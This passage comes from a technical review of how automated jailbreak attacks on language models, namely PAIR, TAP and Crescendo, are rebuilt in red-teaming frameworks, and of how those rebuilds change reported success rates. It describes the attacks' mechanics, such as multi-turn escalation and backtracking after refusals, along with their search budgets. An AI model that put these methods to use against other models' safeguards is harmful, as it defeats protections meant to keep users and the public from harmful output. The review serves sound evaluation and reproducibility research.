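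**4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 responses**

The average was far lower, for instance 28.8 responses per goal against GPT-4, partly because most searches succeeded early.

The paper's results also suggest that the code behind them didn't reach this maximum. Mehrotra and colleagues tested a version without the check in step 2, and it failed on 14 of 50 goals. According to the pseudocode, each failed search should have used all 340 responses, which alone would bring the average over the 50 goals to 95, but the reported average is 55.4. Either the code had a tighter limit than the pseudocode, or the attacker model often failed to supply a usable message. A developer who reimplements TAP from the pseudocode may therefore give it more attempts than the published version had.

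### Crescendo

Crescendo began as a technique for people. The attacker opens with harmless questions and moves towards the goal in small steps, each building on the target model's own replies. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, then automated it with a program named Crescendomation, which most frameworks simply call Crescendo. One run works like this:

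1. The attacker model writes the next message, using the goal, a log of its earlier messages and summaries of the replies.
2. The target model replies with the whole conversation in view.
3. A judge checks for a refusal or a triggered filter. If it finds one, the program deletes the message from the target model's conversation, keeps it in the attacker's log and tries a different message.
4. Otherwise, another judge rates how far the reply achieves the goal, a third checks that judge's reasoning, and the attacker model receives the result.

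Deleting the refused message is called backtracking, and it keeps the refusal from influencing later replies. It works only if the attacker can edit the conversation, which some products don't allow. When Russinovich and colleagues attacked such products by hand, they had to start a new chat after a refusal.

The paper uses GPT-4 as the attacker and all three judges, and runs every model at temperature 0.5. It allows ten rounds and ten backtracks per run, with ten independent runs per goal.

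The maximum number of responses is unclear. In the pseudocode, a refused message uses up a round, which would limit a run to ten responses and the ten runs to 100. But then the limit of ten backtracks could never take effect, and the paper's test of ten rounds with 20 backtracks would make no sense. If refused messages don't use up rounds, a run can produce up to 20 responses and the ten runs up to 200.

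The repeated runs also affect which published figure a new version should try to match. Against GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of individual runs and at least once on 98% of the goals. A framework that runs the attack once per goal should be compared with the 56.2% figure.

The program is weaker than the technique it automates. It achieved 91 of 100 HarmBench goals against GPT-4, and the researchers then achieved the other nine by hand. They had invented the technique and knew which goals the program had failed on, so this doesn't show how many more goals ordinary red-teamers would achieve.

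### The frameworks' versions

PyRIT builds PAIR from its own version of TAP. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.orchestrator.multi_turn.pair_orchestrator* set a single branch, one variation per round, three rounds and no check for off-topic messages. These settings allow three responses per goal, compared with a maximum of 90 in the PAIR paper.

PyRIT's TAP is also smaller than the original. In February 2026, Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack* defaulted to two variations per branch, three surviving branches and five rounds. According to Microsoft's *Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Multi-Turn)*, the tree starts with as many branches as PyRIT will later keep, whereas the paper's tree starts from a single root. If PyRIT uses only those three branches in the first round, the maximum is 3 + 4 × 6 = 27 responses. If it expands them in the first round,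 the maximum is 5 × 6 = 30. With a single root, the same settings would allow 24.

For Crescendo, the defaults in Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.CrescendoAttack* match the paper's ten turns and ten backtracks, but the attack has no setting for repeated runs. *PsychoPass* (2026), which uses PyRIT, describes a backtrack as a new attempt at the same point. This suggests that refused messages don't use up turns, so one run can produce up to 20 responses.

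Even PyRIT users do not all run Crescendo with the same limits. *PsychoPass* allowed eight turns and two backtracks, for a maximum of ten responses. Microsoft's worked example allows seven turns and four backtracks, for a maximum of 11.

Garak uses the paper's search settings for TAP but different models. In August 2026, its defaults were Ministral 8B as the attacker and GPT-5 nano as the evaluator. The "keep_last_n" setting was set to 1, so the attacker apparently received only the latest exchange. In the paper, the attacker has access to all past attempts on its branch.

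HarmBench includes PAIR and TAP. The attacks in its paper don't include Crescendo, which appeared two months later.

The table gives default settings, except in the row for the PAIR experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. A dash means the value is unconfirmed, and in some of these cases the framework may not offer the attack.

| Attack and version | Attacker model | Search limits | Judge during the search | Target model's settings | Most responses per goal |
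|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, paper (July 2024) | Mixtral 8x7B | 30 streams, 3 rounds | Llama Guard, yes or no | Temperature 0, 150 tokens | 90 |
| PAIR, PyRIT (April 2025) | Operator's choice | 1 stream, 3 rounds | Operator's choice, success at 0.8 out of 1 | Operator's choice | 3 |
| PAIR, HarmBench (February 2024) | — | — | Mixtral 8x7B | — | — |
| PAIR, garak | — | — | — | — | — |
| PAIR, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) | Vicuna-13B | 3 streams, 3 rounds | Qwen3-30B | Temperature 0.8, or 0.6 for Qwen3 | 9 |
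| TAP, paper | Vicuna-13B | 4 variations, 10 branches, 10 rounds | GPT-4, success at 10 out of 10 | Temperature 0 where possible, 150 tokens | 340 |
| TAP, PyRIT (February 2026) | Operator's choice | 2 variations, 3 branches, 5 rounds | Success at 0.8 out of 1 (June 2025) | Operator's choice | 27 or 30 |
| TAP, garak (August 2026) | Ministral 8B | 4 variations, 10 branches, 10 rounds | GPT-5 nano | — | 340, if the tree grows as in the paper |
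| TAP, HarmBench (February 2024) | — | — | Mixtral 8x7B | — | — |
| Crescendo, paper | GPT-4 | 10 runs, 10 rounds, 10 backtracks | Three GPT-4 judges | Temperature 0.5 | 100 or 200 |
| Crescendo, PyRIT (February 2026) | Operator's choice | 1 run, 10 turns, 10 backtracks | Success at 0.7 out of 1 (July 2025) | Operator's choice | 20 |
| Crescendo, garak | — | — | — | — | — |
| All three, promptfoo | — | — | — | — | — |

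Copying the paper's settings into a framework doesn't always reproduce the paper's search. If a PyRIT user sets TAP to four variations, ten branches and ten rounds, the tree starts with ten branches instead of one and can produce a maximum of 370 or 400 responses instead of 340.

A user could also match the paper's maximum by raising PyRIT's PAIR to 90 rounds, but this would be one long stream, and Chao and colleagues saw the attacker model get stuck in long streams. Running the three-round version 30 times would be much closer to the paper's method. So would running PyRIT's TAP with 30 branches, one variation, three rounds and no off-topic check, which should produce 30 parallel streams. Neither approach would automatically supply the paper's three sets of instructions.

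Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.multi_turn.crescendo* includes Crescendo's turn limit in the attacker model's instructions, so an attacker with eight turns may plan to escalate faster than one with ten. Researchers therefore can't cut off a ten-turn transcript after eight turns to find out what an eight-turn attack would have achieved.

The same code uses the attacker model to detect refusals unless the operator chooses another judge. Changing the attacker model may therefore also change how often the program backtracks.

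### Deliberate changes

For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed models that some attacks originally relied on, usually as the evaluator, with Mixtral 8x7B. This reduced costs and let them compare how much computing each attack needs, but they acknowledge that it may make the attacks less effective. The Scale AI team used HarmBench's default settings when it compared human red-teamers with PAIR and five other automated attacks, so its figures for PAIR may reflect this substitution.

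Nguyen and colleagues adapted PAIR to the models and computing power they had, and say they did not intend to reproduce the original scores. They used nine responses, a tenth of the original paper's maximum, and only the last response from each stream could count toward the final score. PAIR's 20.7% success rate under their model judge therefore comes from a much smaller search than the one Chao and colleagues published.

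*MT-JailBench* changes Crescendo in a way that makes it easier to compare with other multi-turn attacks. Its version uses the same five-point judge as two of the other attacks and retries a turn when the judge gives the lowest score. The original backtracks only after a refusal or a triggered filter, so the two versions could take different next steps after an irrelevant reply that isn't a refusal.

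Sometimes researchers have to change an attack because the original materials aren't available. Russinovich and colleagues wanted to compare Crescendo with an attack that puts many example exchanges before the request, but they found no published code, so they wrote their own version. They took the examples from another dataset and used 100 instead of the recommended 128. In the same comparison, they gave PAIR a GPT-4 attacker so that every attack that needed an attacker model would use the same one, but this may have put PAIR at a disadvantage. When Chao and colleagues compared three attacker models for PAIR, GPT-3.5 did worst, which they attributed partly to its safety training.

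PyRIT may run a single stream deliberately, to save resources, or because of an oversight. The pseudocode in the PAIR paper covers one stream, and a separate passage explains how to run many in parallel. A developer who followed only the pseudocode would produce PyRIT's version.

### Choices the papers leave open

Papers on attacks often explain a procedure without specifying every number. Crescendo's rule about refused messages is unclear, and the maximum changes by a factor of two depending on how the rule is read. Its pseudocode also doesn't stop after a success, although the text describes a program that continues until it succeeds. PyRIT's version stops at the first reply whose score reaches the threshold.

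A framework whose judge gives graded scores also has to choose a threshold. The pseudocode for PAIR lists one among its inputs but never uses it, because the judge answers only yes or no. PyRIT's PAIR uses 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its TAP had the same default in Microsoft's documentation from June 2025. If the 1-to-10 scale in the TAP paper is mapped evenly onto that range, 0.8 corresponds to 8.2. An answer rated 9 would then end the search in PyRIT but not in the paper's version.

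TAP's round limit is also ambiguous. The text allows ten rounds, but the pseudocode repeats the loop while the depth of the tree is "at most" ten. If the root has depth zero, the pseudocode gives 11 rounds and up to 380 responses.

Parallel streams make it unclear how to count queries. Chao and colleagues report an average of ten queries per success against Vicuna. If all 30 streams sent their first message at once, even the quickest success would use 30 queries. Chao and colleagues presumably ran the streams in sequence or counted only up to the first success. Another team could count every message sent and report a much higher query count for the same attack.

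The "original" settings may also depend on the edition of the paper. Mehrotra and colleagues describe PAIR's defaults as Vicuna-13B for the attacker and GPT-4 for the judge, whereas the July 2024 edition uses Mixtral and Llama Guard. In their tests against Llama 2, PAIR failed on every goal and used an average of 60 queries, which implies 20 streams of three rounds rather than 30 streams. Two teams could therefore both claim to use PAIR's original settings while using different attackers, judges and query budgets.

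### Mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues used a model judge that follows StrongREJECT, which converts its two ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging them. An earlier thesis on the same study omitted this conversion from its equation, and their paper restores it. Code written from the thesis's equation would count every response that isn't a refusal as a success, because the lowest possible average without the conversion is 1, above the success threshold of 0.5. The thesis reports scores between 0 and 1, so its own code may well have included the conversion.

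The documentation of NeuralTrust, a security company with its own version of Crescendo, contains a smaller mistake. It labels the default limit of ten turns "N from paper", but in the paper N is the number of independent runs and R is the number of rounds. Both are ten, so the default value is unaffected, but a user might think the setting gives ten runs rather than one conversation of ten turns.

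Software can also change a user's settings even when it implements the attack correctly. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, includes a Crescendo test with a documented limit of 50 turns. If a user asks for 60, the program reduces the number to 50 without a warning. It also uses one score to decide when to stop attacking and another to decide whether the attack succeeded. A user who changes only the first may expect a stricter definition of success, but the change affects only when the attack stops.

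A framework's version of an attack can match all of the paper's search limits and still differ in other settings. An example configuration in HiveTrace's *Crescendo Attack* keeps the paper's ten rounds, ten runs and limit of ten refusals, but it uses a Gemini model as attacker, a small GPT-4.1 model as judge and a target temperature of almost 0. The paper uses GPT-4 as both attacker and judge, and a target temperature of 0.5.

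### Why frameworks make different choices

Cost explains a good part of HarmBench's design. Its main results cover 29 text models. Running the TAP paper's version of the attack on all of them with HarmBench's 400 text goals could take up to 3.9 million target responses (29 models × 400 goals × 340 responses per goal). Each message would need a check that it was on topic, and each response would then need a verdict from the evaluator. Using GPT-4 for both would be very expensive. A company can also change or withdraw a closed model, while anyone can keep a copy of an open one. A research benchmark has good reason to accept a weaker evaluator if every attack can use it and other teams can get the same one later.

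A scanner has to look for many kinds of weakness in one session. Dheekonda and colleagues describe garak as a scanner with dozens of probe categories, including security flaws, bias and false statements. TAP can send hundreds of messages in a single attack, which makes it poorly suited to such a scan, and the stable release of garak from June 2026 didn't run it unless the user selected it. Garak's default attacker model for TAP is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, though probably slowly.

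By default, garak's TAP also has only one goal, so its attack success rate (ASR) can only be 0% or 100%, however large the tree is. A result from one goal may be enough to show that a product has a weakness, but it is not comparable with the rate in the TAP paper, which comes from 50 goals.

PyRIT is for operators, who choose a target and an attack, look at the result and decide what to try next. An operator can start with a small tree and widen the search if the attack doesn't succeed easily. The small defaults suit this work, but three failed attempts by PAIR are very weak evidence that a model is safe.

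The operator also has to supply the attacker model. Microsoft's documentation recommends an unfiltered one to avoid refusals. Many outside testers can't get an unfiltered version of a leading model, so their "PyRIT Crescendo" may be much weaker than the one Microsoft's red team runs.

Promptfoo users describe their tests in a configuration file, which Dheekonda and colleagues present as a way to make the work reproducible. They work for Dreadnode, which sells a competing tool, but their description is fair to promptfoo on this point. A developer can save the file with the product's code and run the same tests after each change. But the file is a complete record only if it includes every setting, because an update to promptfoo could change an unrecorded default.

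## What reimplementation does to reported success rates

Listing the differences between a published attack and a framework's version doesn't show how much the attack success rate (ASR) will change. The largest attempt to measure this is Jailbreak Foundry, the system behind the comparison of 30 attacks on ten models. Before that comparison, Fang and colleagues ran each rebuilt attack under its original paper's settings and checked the result against the published rate.

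### How agents rebuild an attack

The 30 attacks date from October 2023 to December 2025. The original authors had released usable code for 22 of them, and for the other eight there was only the paper. Each attack goes through the following steps:

1. A planning agent reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and any released code. It writes a specification that lists the steps, prompt templates and default settings.
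2. A coding agent writes the attack from the specification. It may consult the released code but not the paper.
3. An auditing agent compares the new code with the specification line by line, without running it, and sends it back if anything is missing or different. This continues until the auditor accepts the code or the allowed rounds run out.
4. The system runs the attack on the paper's benchmark and target model, and subtracts the published ASR from the new one.
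5. If the new ASR is more than 10 percentage points too low, another agent looks for the cause and edits the code once. The system then repeats the test.

The planner, coder and auditor are models from three different companies, and the process takes an average of 28.2 minutes per attack. When a paper reported several results, Fang and colleagues used one from its main table, for the most recent GPT model. They used the original judge where they could, but replaced the human judges of three attacks with GPT-4o.

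The new rates were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones. The table shows 10 of the 30 attacks, including all six whose rates differed by more than 10 points.

| Attack | Target model | Published ASR | New ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62.0% | 64.0% | +2.0 |
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 86.0% | −8.0 |
| ReNeLLM | GPT-4 | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
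| SATA-ELP | GPT-4o | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| SCP | GPT-4 | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |
| GTA | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| EquaCode | GPT-4o | 87.1% | 96.0% | +8.9 |

### How faithful the copies are

The average difference of +0.26 points understates the typical error, because copies that scored too high cancel out copies that scored too low. Fang and colleagues report a mean absolute difference, which ignores the direction of each error, of 5.7 points. Eighteen copies came within five points of the published rate, six missed by between five and ten, and six missed by more than ten. That is a respectable result for half an hour of unsupervised work, but a reader can't assume that any particular copy matches its original.

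Three of the printed differences don't match the rates beside them, though the errors are too small to change the overall result. TrojFill fell from 97.0% to 87.5%, a drop of 9.5 points, but the printed difference is −6.3. RTS-Attack fell by 4.2 points, printed as −2.2, and QueryAttack rose by 1.8, printed as +1.2. The reported mean difference of +0.26 matches the rates, but the reported mean absolute difference of 5.7 matches the printed differences and would be 5.9 if calculated from the rates.

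The repair step matters more, because it pushes the average upward. Fang and colleagues report that the six attacks that went through it started an average of 16.2 points below their published rates. Without repair, the mean difference from published rates across all 30 attacks would have been about −1.8 points. The rule for keeping a repair also favours high rates, because the system keeps an edited version that scores at least as high as the old one, even if it overshoots the published rate by more than the old one fell short.

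Four attacks scored more than 10 points too high, but the system had no repair step for those. If it had brought all four exactly to their published rates, the copies would have been more faithful, with the mean absolute difference falling from 5.9 to 3.8. But the headline figure, the mean difference, would have looked worse, moving from +0.26 to about −1.9.

Reported rates can also rise because the coding agent's instructions require the system to leave a goal out of the ASR if a call to a language model fails permanently during the attack. An attack that succeeds on 40 of 50 goals and crashes on five would then score 40 ÷ 45, or 89%, instead of 80%. The instructions describe this rule as a way to avoid inflating the rate, but it does that only when the dropped goal would otherwise have counted as a success.

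Half of the attacks had published rates of 90% or more, which left them little room to rise. Those 15 fell by an average of 3.2 points, and the other 15 rose by an average of 3.7. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a saturated test is uninformative. GTA's reimplementation matched its published rate of 100%, for example, but several quite different versions of a strong attack might achieve 100% on the same goals.

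Even if a reimplementation exactly matches the published success rate, the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewriting the code. The new code is run later than the original, by which time the company may have changed the target model, and some attacks also have a new judge. The effects of these changes can cancel each other out. To separate them, a team would have to run the old and new code side by side, on the same goals and with the same target model.

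Fang and colleagues compared the original version of an attack called Past Tense with a reimplementation, but on only three goals. Both versions succeeded on the same two goals and failed on the third. On one goal, the original succeeded on its first attempt and the reimplementation on its third. They also inspected the code of four other attacks by hand, scoring each on eight criteria, and all four passed. ReNeLLM, one of the four, scored 13 out of 16 although its ASR was 13.5 points above the published figure. The inspection found only small differences, such as a fixed temperature of 0.5 where the original picks a new value for each call.

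ISA, which has the largest shortfall, is a similar case. The repair agent found that the copy's main logic already matched the original code, and the paper attributes the remaining 16 points to details such as message formatting, limits on response length and differences between providers. If that explanation is right, a copy can follow the published method almost exactly and still fall well short of the published rate.

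### What the authors' code adds

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the released code as well, to find out how much the code helped. The second time, the agents read the code but did not run it.

| Attack | Published ASR | Rebuilt from the paper alone | Rebuilt with the authors' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
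| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100% | 51.4% | 100% |
| Reported mean | 77.0% | 66.5% | 86.3% |

(Most of the paper-only rates come from subtracting the reported gain from the rate with code. The rows average 66.3% and 87.1%, slightly different from the reported means.)

The code made the largest difference for GTA, at 48.6 points. GTA is a multi-turn attack, and its rebuilt version has 1,385 lines, compared with 118 for EquaCode, so its paper had far more to leave out. According to Fang and colleagues, the code mostly settled low-level choices and did not reveal new mechanisms. It supplied default values that the papers never state, longer background text for the roles in a prompt, and strict rules for the format of a model's output. Format rules matter because an attack with several stages fails if one stage can't parse the output of the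 one before, even if the idea behind the attack is good.

Having the code clearly improved the reproduction of GTA, but in the other four cases the version rebuilt without code was closer to the published rate. SATA-MLM's rate was off by 14.8 points without code and by 20 with it. The mean rate was 10.5 points below the published mean without code and 9.3 points above it with code, so the two means were about equally far off. The paper nevertheless treats the higher rates with code as evidence that code improves a reproduction.

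A reimplementation that succeeds more often than the original is a stronger attack, which a company testing its own product may prefer, but it is not a more faithful copy. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's gain partly to more persistent retries, which reduced the number of invalid or refused attempts. A researcher who used this version to represent SATA-MLM would give it an advantage that the published attack may not have had.

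The five attacks are also not typical of the 30, because the team chose some of them for their large gains. In the main test, the 22 attacks with released code came out 2.0 points too high on average, and the eight without it came out about 4.5 points too low. The mean absolute differences were similar, at 6.2 and 5.2 points. Attacks without released code might be easier to describe in a paper.

Another experiment changed the agents but kept the attack the same. When a different model, Kimi K2.5, did the planning, GTA's ASR fell from 100% to 46%, although the agents had the same paper and code. With no planner, the ASR was 94%. An incorrect specification from the planner was apparently worse than none, because the coder follows it and the auditor checks the code against it. Two human programmers working from the same paper could presumably also produce very different versions of an attack.

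Fang and colleagues describe these lower rates as degradation, which is fair for GTA but doubtful for ReNeLLM. ReNeLLM's published ASR is 58.9%, and the standard set of agents produced a version that scored 72.4%. The five altered sets, each with one agent replaced or removed, produced versions that scored between 54% and 66%. All five were closer to the published figure than the standard set's version was.

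### How the differences reach published rankings

Differences of this size can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In published results on AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the target model and GPT-4 as the judge, TAP leads EquaCode by 94.0% to 87.1%. In the rebuilt versions, EquaCode leads by 96.0% to 86.0%. Similarly, PAIR leads ReNeLLM on GPT-4 by 3.1 points in the published results but trails it by 8.4 points in the rebuilt versions.

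Researchers who introduce a new attack have to compare it with older ones. They can rebuild the older attacks, but this takes work, and they have little incentive to do it well because a weak copy makes the new attack look better. For example, a new attack that succeeds on 80% of goals would beat the version of GTA that agents rebuilt from the paper alone, but would lose to the published GTA by 20 points.

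Researchers can instead copy the older rates from earlier papers. This avoids a bad reimplementation, but the copied rates depend on the earlier paper's judge, goals, budget and version of the target model. Researchers must also choose which figure to copy. For PAIR against GPT-4, they could find 62% in the table by Fang and colleagues, 39% in a later comparison on AdvBench, and 34% on JailbreakBench, a shared list of 100 goals with its own judge. A new attack with a rate of 50% would appear worse than PAIR if they copied the first figure and better if they copied either of the others.

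In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) present an attack program that evolves a population of prompts, and report a 100% ASR on all 36 target models they tested. They took all their figures for older attacks from earlier papers. They are unusually open about this, stating that the judges, budgets and model versions differ and that the tables are not a controlled comparison.

PAIR is designed for about 20 queries per goal, whereas REPRO continues until its judge accepts a response or the search reaches its limit. REPRO's median was 24 queries, but one goal took 5,589. Up to eight of its first 24 prompts can be drawn from attacks that worked on earlier goals, so the median omits some of the work that produced those prompts. In the columns labelled GPT-4, the older attacks were tested on GPT-4, but REPRO was tested on GPT-4o.

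Despite these warnings, Alotaibi and Ahmed print the best results in bold and describe REPRO as the only method to reach 100% on every HarmBench target model in their table. Readers who look only at the table will see a ranking. At least one copied figure seems to be wrong. The AdvBench table lists PAIR at 4% against Llama 2 and cites the TAP paper, but PAIR failed on every goal in that paper. The table lists TAP at 0%, so the two entries may have been swapped.

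Qwen3-8B both guides REPRO's search and assigns its final score. To test whether this judge was too lenient, Alotaibi and Ahmed had GPT-4 rescore 365 stored responses. They write that the two models disagreed on 60 and that GPT-4 was more permissive in 54 of those. But their table, as labeled, shows the reverse, with Qwen3-8B counting 54 responses as successes that GPT-4 rejected.

The table is probably right. The team drew a sample in which about 70% of responses were successes, and in the table Qwen3 counts 237 of the 365, or 65%, as successes. If the labels were reversed, Qwen3 would have counted only 35%. If the table is right, GPT-4 rejected 23% of the responses that Qwen3 accepted. REPRO might still have reached 100% with GPT-4 as its judge, because the search would have continued after each rejection, but it would probably have needed more queries.

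Copied figures can also lead to the wrong explanation for a difference. An attack that Alotaibi and Ahmed call Adaptive RS has a published ASR of 100% on AdvBench but only 78% to 93% on JailbreakBench. They attribute the drop to a stricter judge rather than harder goals. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) breaks down the JailbreakBench results by the source of the goals. Against Vicuna and Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 100% of the goals taken from AdvBench but on only 82% and 85% of the newly written ones. The choice of goals therefore explains much of the drop on those two models. PAIR's rate against Vicuna varied even more, from 58% on the new goals to 83% on those from AdvBench.

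Shen and colleagues compare multi-turn attacks by features, such as whether each one uses a panel of judges, instead of copying success rates from other papers. They leave reruns with a common judge to future work. Their approach prevents a misleading ranking, but readers don't learn whether the new attack is better than Crescendo.

### Which remedies would help

The most direct evidence would come from running an attack's reference implementation and a framework's version of it with the same goals, target model, judge and budget. As of October 2026, no published test seems to do this for PAIR, TAP or Crescendo in any of the major frameworks. The comparison of Past Tense on three goals comes about as close as any published work.

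Released code would make such tests possible, and the GTA result shows how much a paper can leave out. But the code has to be run, because agents that only read the code for SATA-MLM and SATA-ELP produced versions that scored 16 to 20 points too high.

Released transcripts let another team rejudge the original responses, but they are less reliable for retesting a commercial model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that after the JailbreakBench team released its attacks, the success rate of those made with GCG fell to about 5% on GPT models, probably because of safety patches. On GPT-3.5, these attacks had previously succeeded on 44% to 50% of goals. A team that replayed them later could easily have concluded that the original result was wrong.

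Shared benchmarks fix the goals and often the judge, but papers that name the same benchmark may still use different subsets of it. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, use a subset of 50 AdvBench requests that leaves out near-duplicates, so a success rate on the full list would not be comparable with theirs. Shared benchmarks also don't fix the attack's code or budget.

Simple conformance tests could find faults in the code. In ordinary software, a conformance test gives a program fixed inputs and checks that it behaves as the specification requires. To test an attack, a short script with prepared replies could replace the target model. If the script always refuses, PAIR with its paper's settings should send exactly 90 messages, while PyRIT's default version would send three. If the script refuses only the second message, Crescendo should delete that message from the conversation and try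 another. Such a test needs no harmful content and gives the same result every time. Jailbreak Foundry's own running test checks only that the code finishes without an error, and its auditor never runs the code.

Passing a conformance test wouldn't guarantee the same ASR, because prompts and models also matter. A second test could compare the two versions goal by goal. Let b be the number of goals that only the original achieves, c the number that only the copy achieves, and n the total. Then

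**ASR of the copy − ASR of the original = (c − b) ÷ n**

If both versions achieve 30 of 50 goals, the difference is zero, but they might have achieved the same 30 goals or have only ten in common, with b and c both equal to 20. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about judges, which can produce identical success rates while scoring individual responses differently. Since attacks involve chance, the team should also run the original twice to see how many goals change outcome between runs of the same code.

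Such a comparison needs about 300 goals to bring the 95% margin of error on the difference in success rates down to five percentage points. This assumes that the attack succeeds on a fifth of the goals in only one of the two versions, and that the true success rates are equal.

Matched-budget reruns, which Alotaibi and Ahmed name as future work for PAIR and TAP, address the remaining problem. The labour is no longer a strong reason not to run them. At Jailbreak Foundry's average speed, agents could rebuild five older attacks in under two and a half hours, though someone would still have to check the copies and pay for the runs.

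One reasonable objection to testing every attack in a common setup is that an attack's designers choose its settings to work together, so a limit that suits one attack can cripple another. Adaptive RS may use up to 10,000 queries per goal and needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to its words. With 24 queries and no probabilities, it would hardly be the same attack, and a low success rate would show only that it doesn't suit those conditions. For this reason, Fang and colleagues kept each paper's settings in their large comparison and plotted success against the number of tokens used. PAIR and GTA had high success rates but used far more tokens than ReNeLLM and EquaCode, which did comparably well.

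The objection is correct when someone is checking whether a published claim holds up, because the claim was about the attack with its own settings. It is weaker when a company is deciding which attack to worry about, because an attack that can't work within a real attacker's limits is less of a threat, however well it performs elsewhere.

Researchers can answer both questions by running each attack with its original settings and again under the common limits. For the second run, each attack should get the same amount of tuning on a separate set of goals, since researchers who introduce a new attack have usually tuned their own. If an attack does well with its original settings and badly under the common limits, they can report both rates, and readers can use the one that fits the attacker they have in mind.
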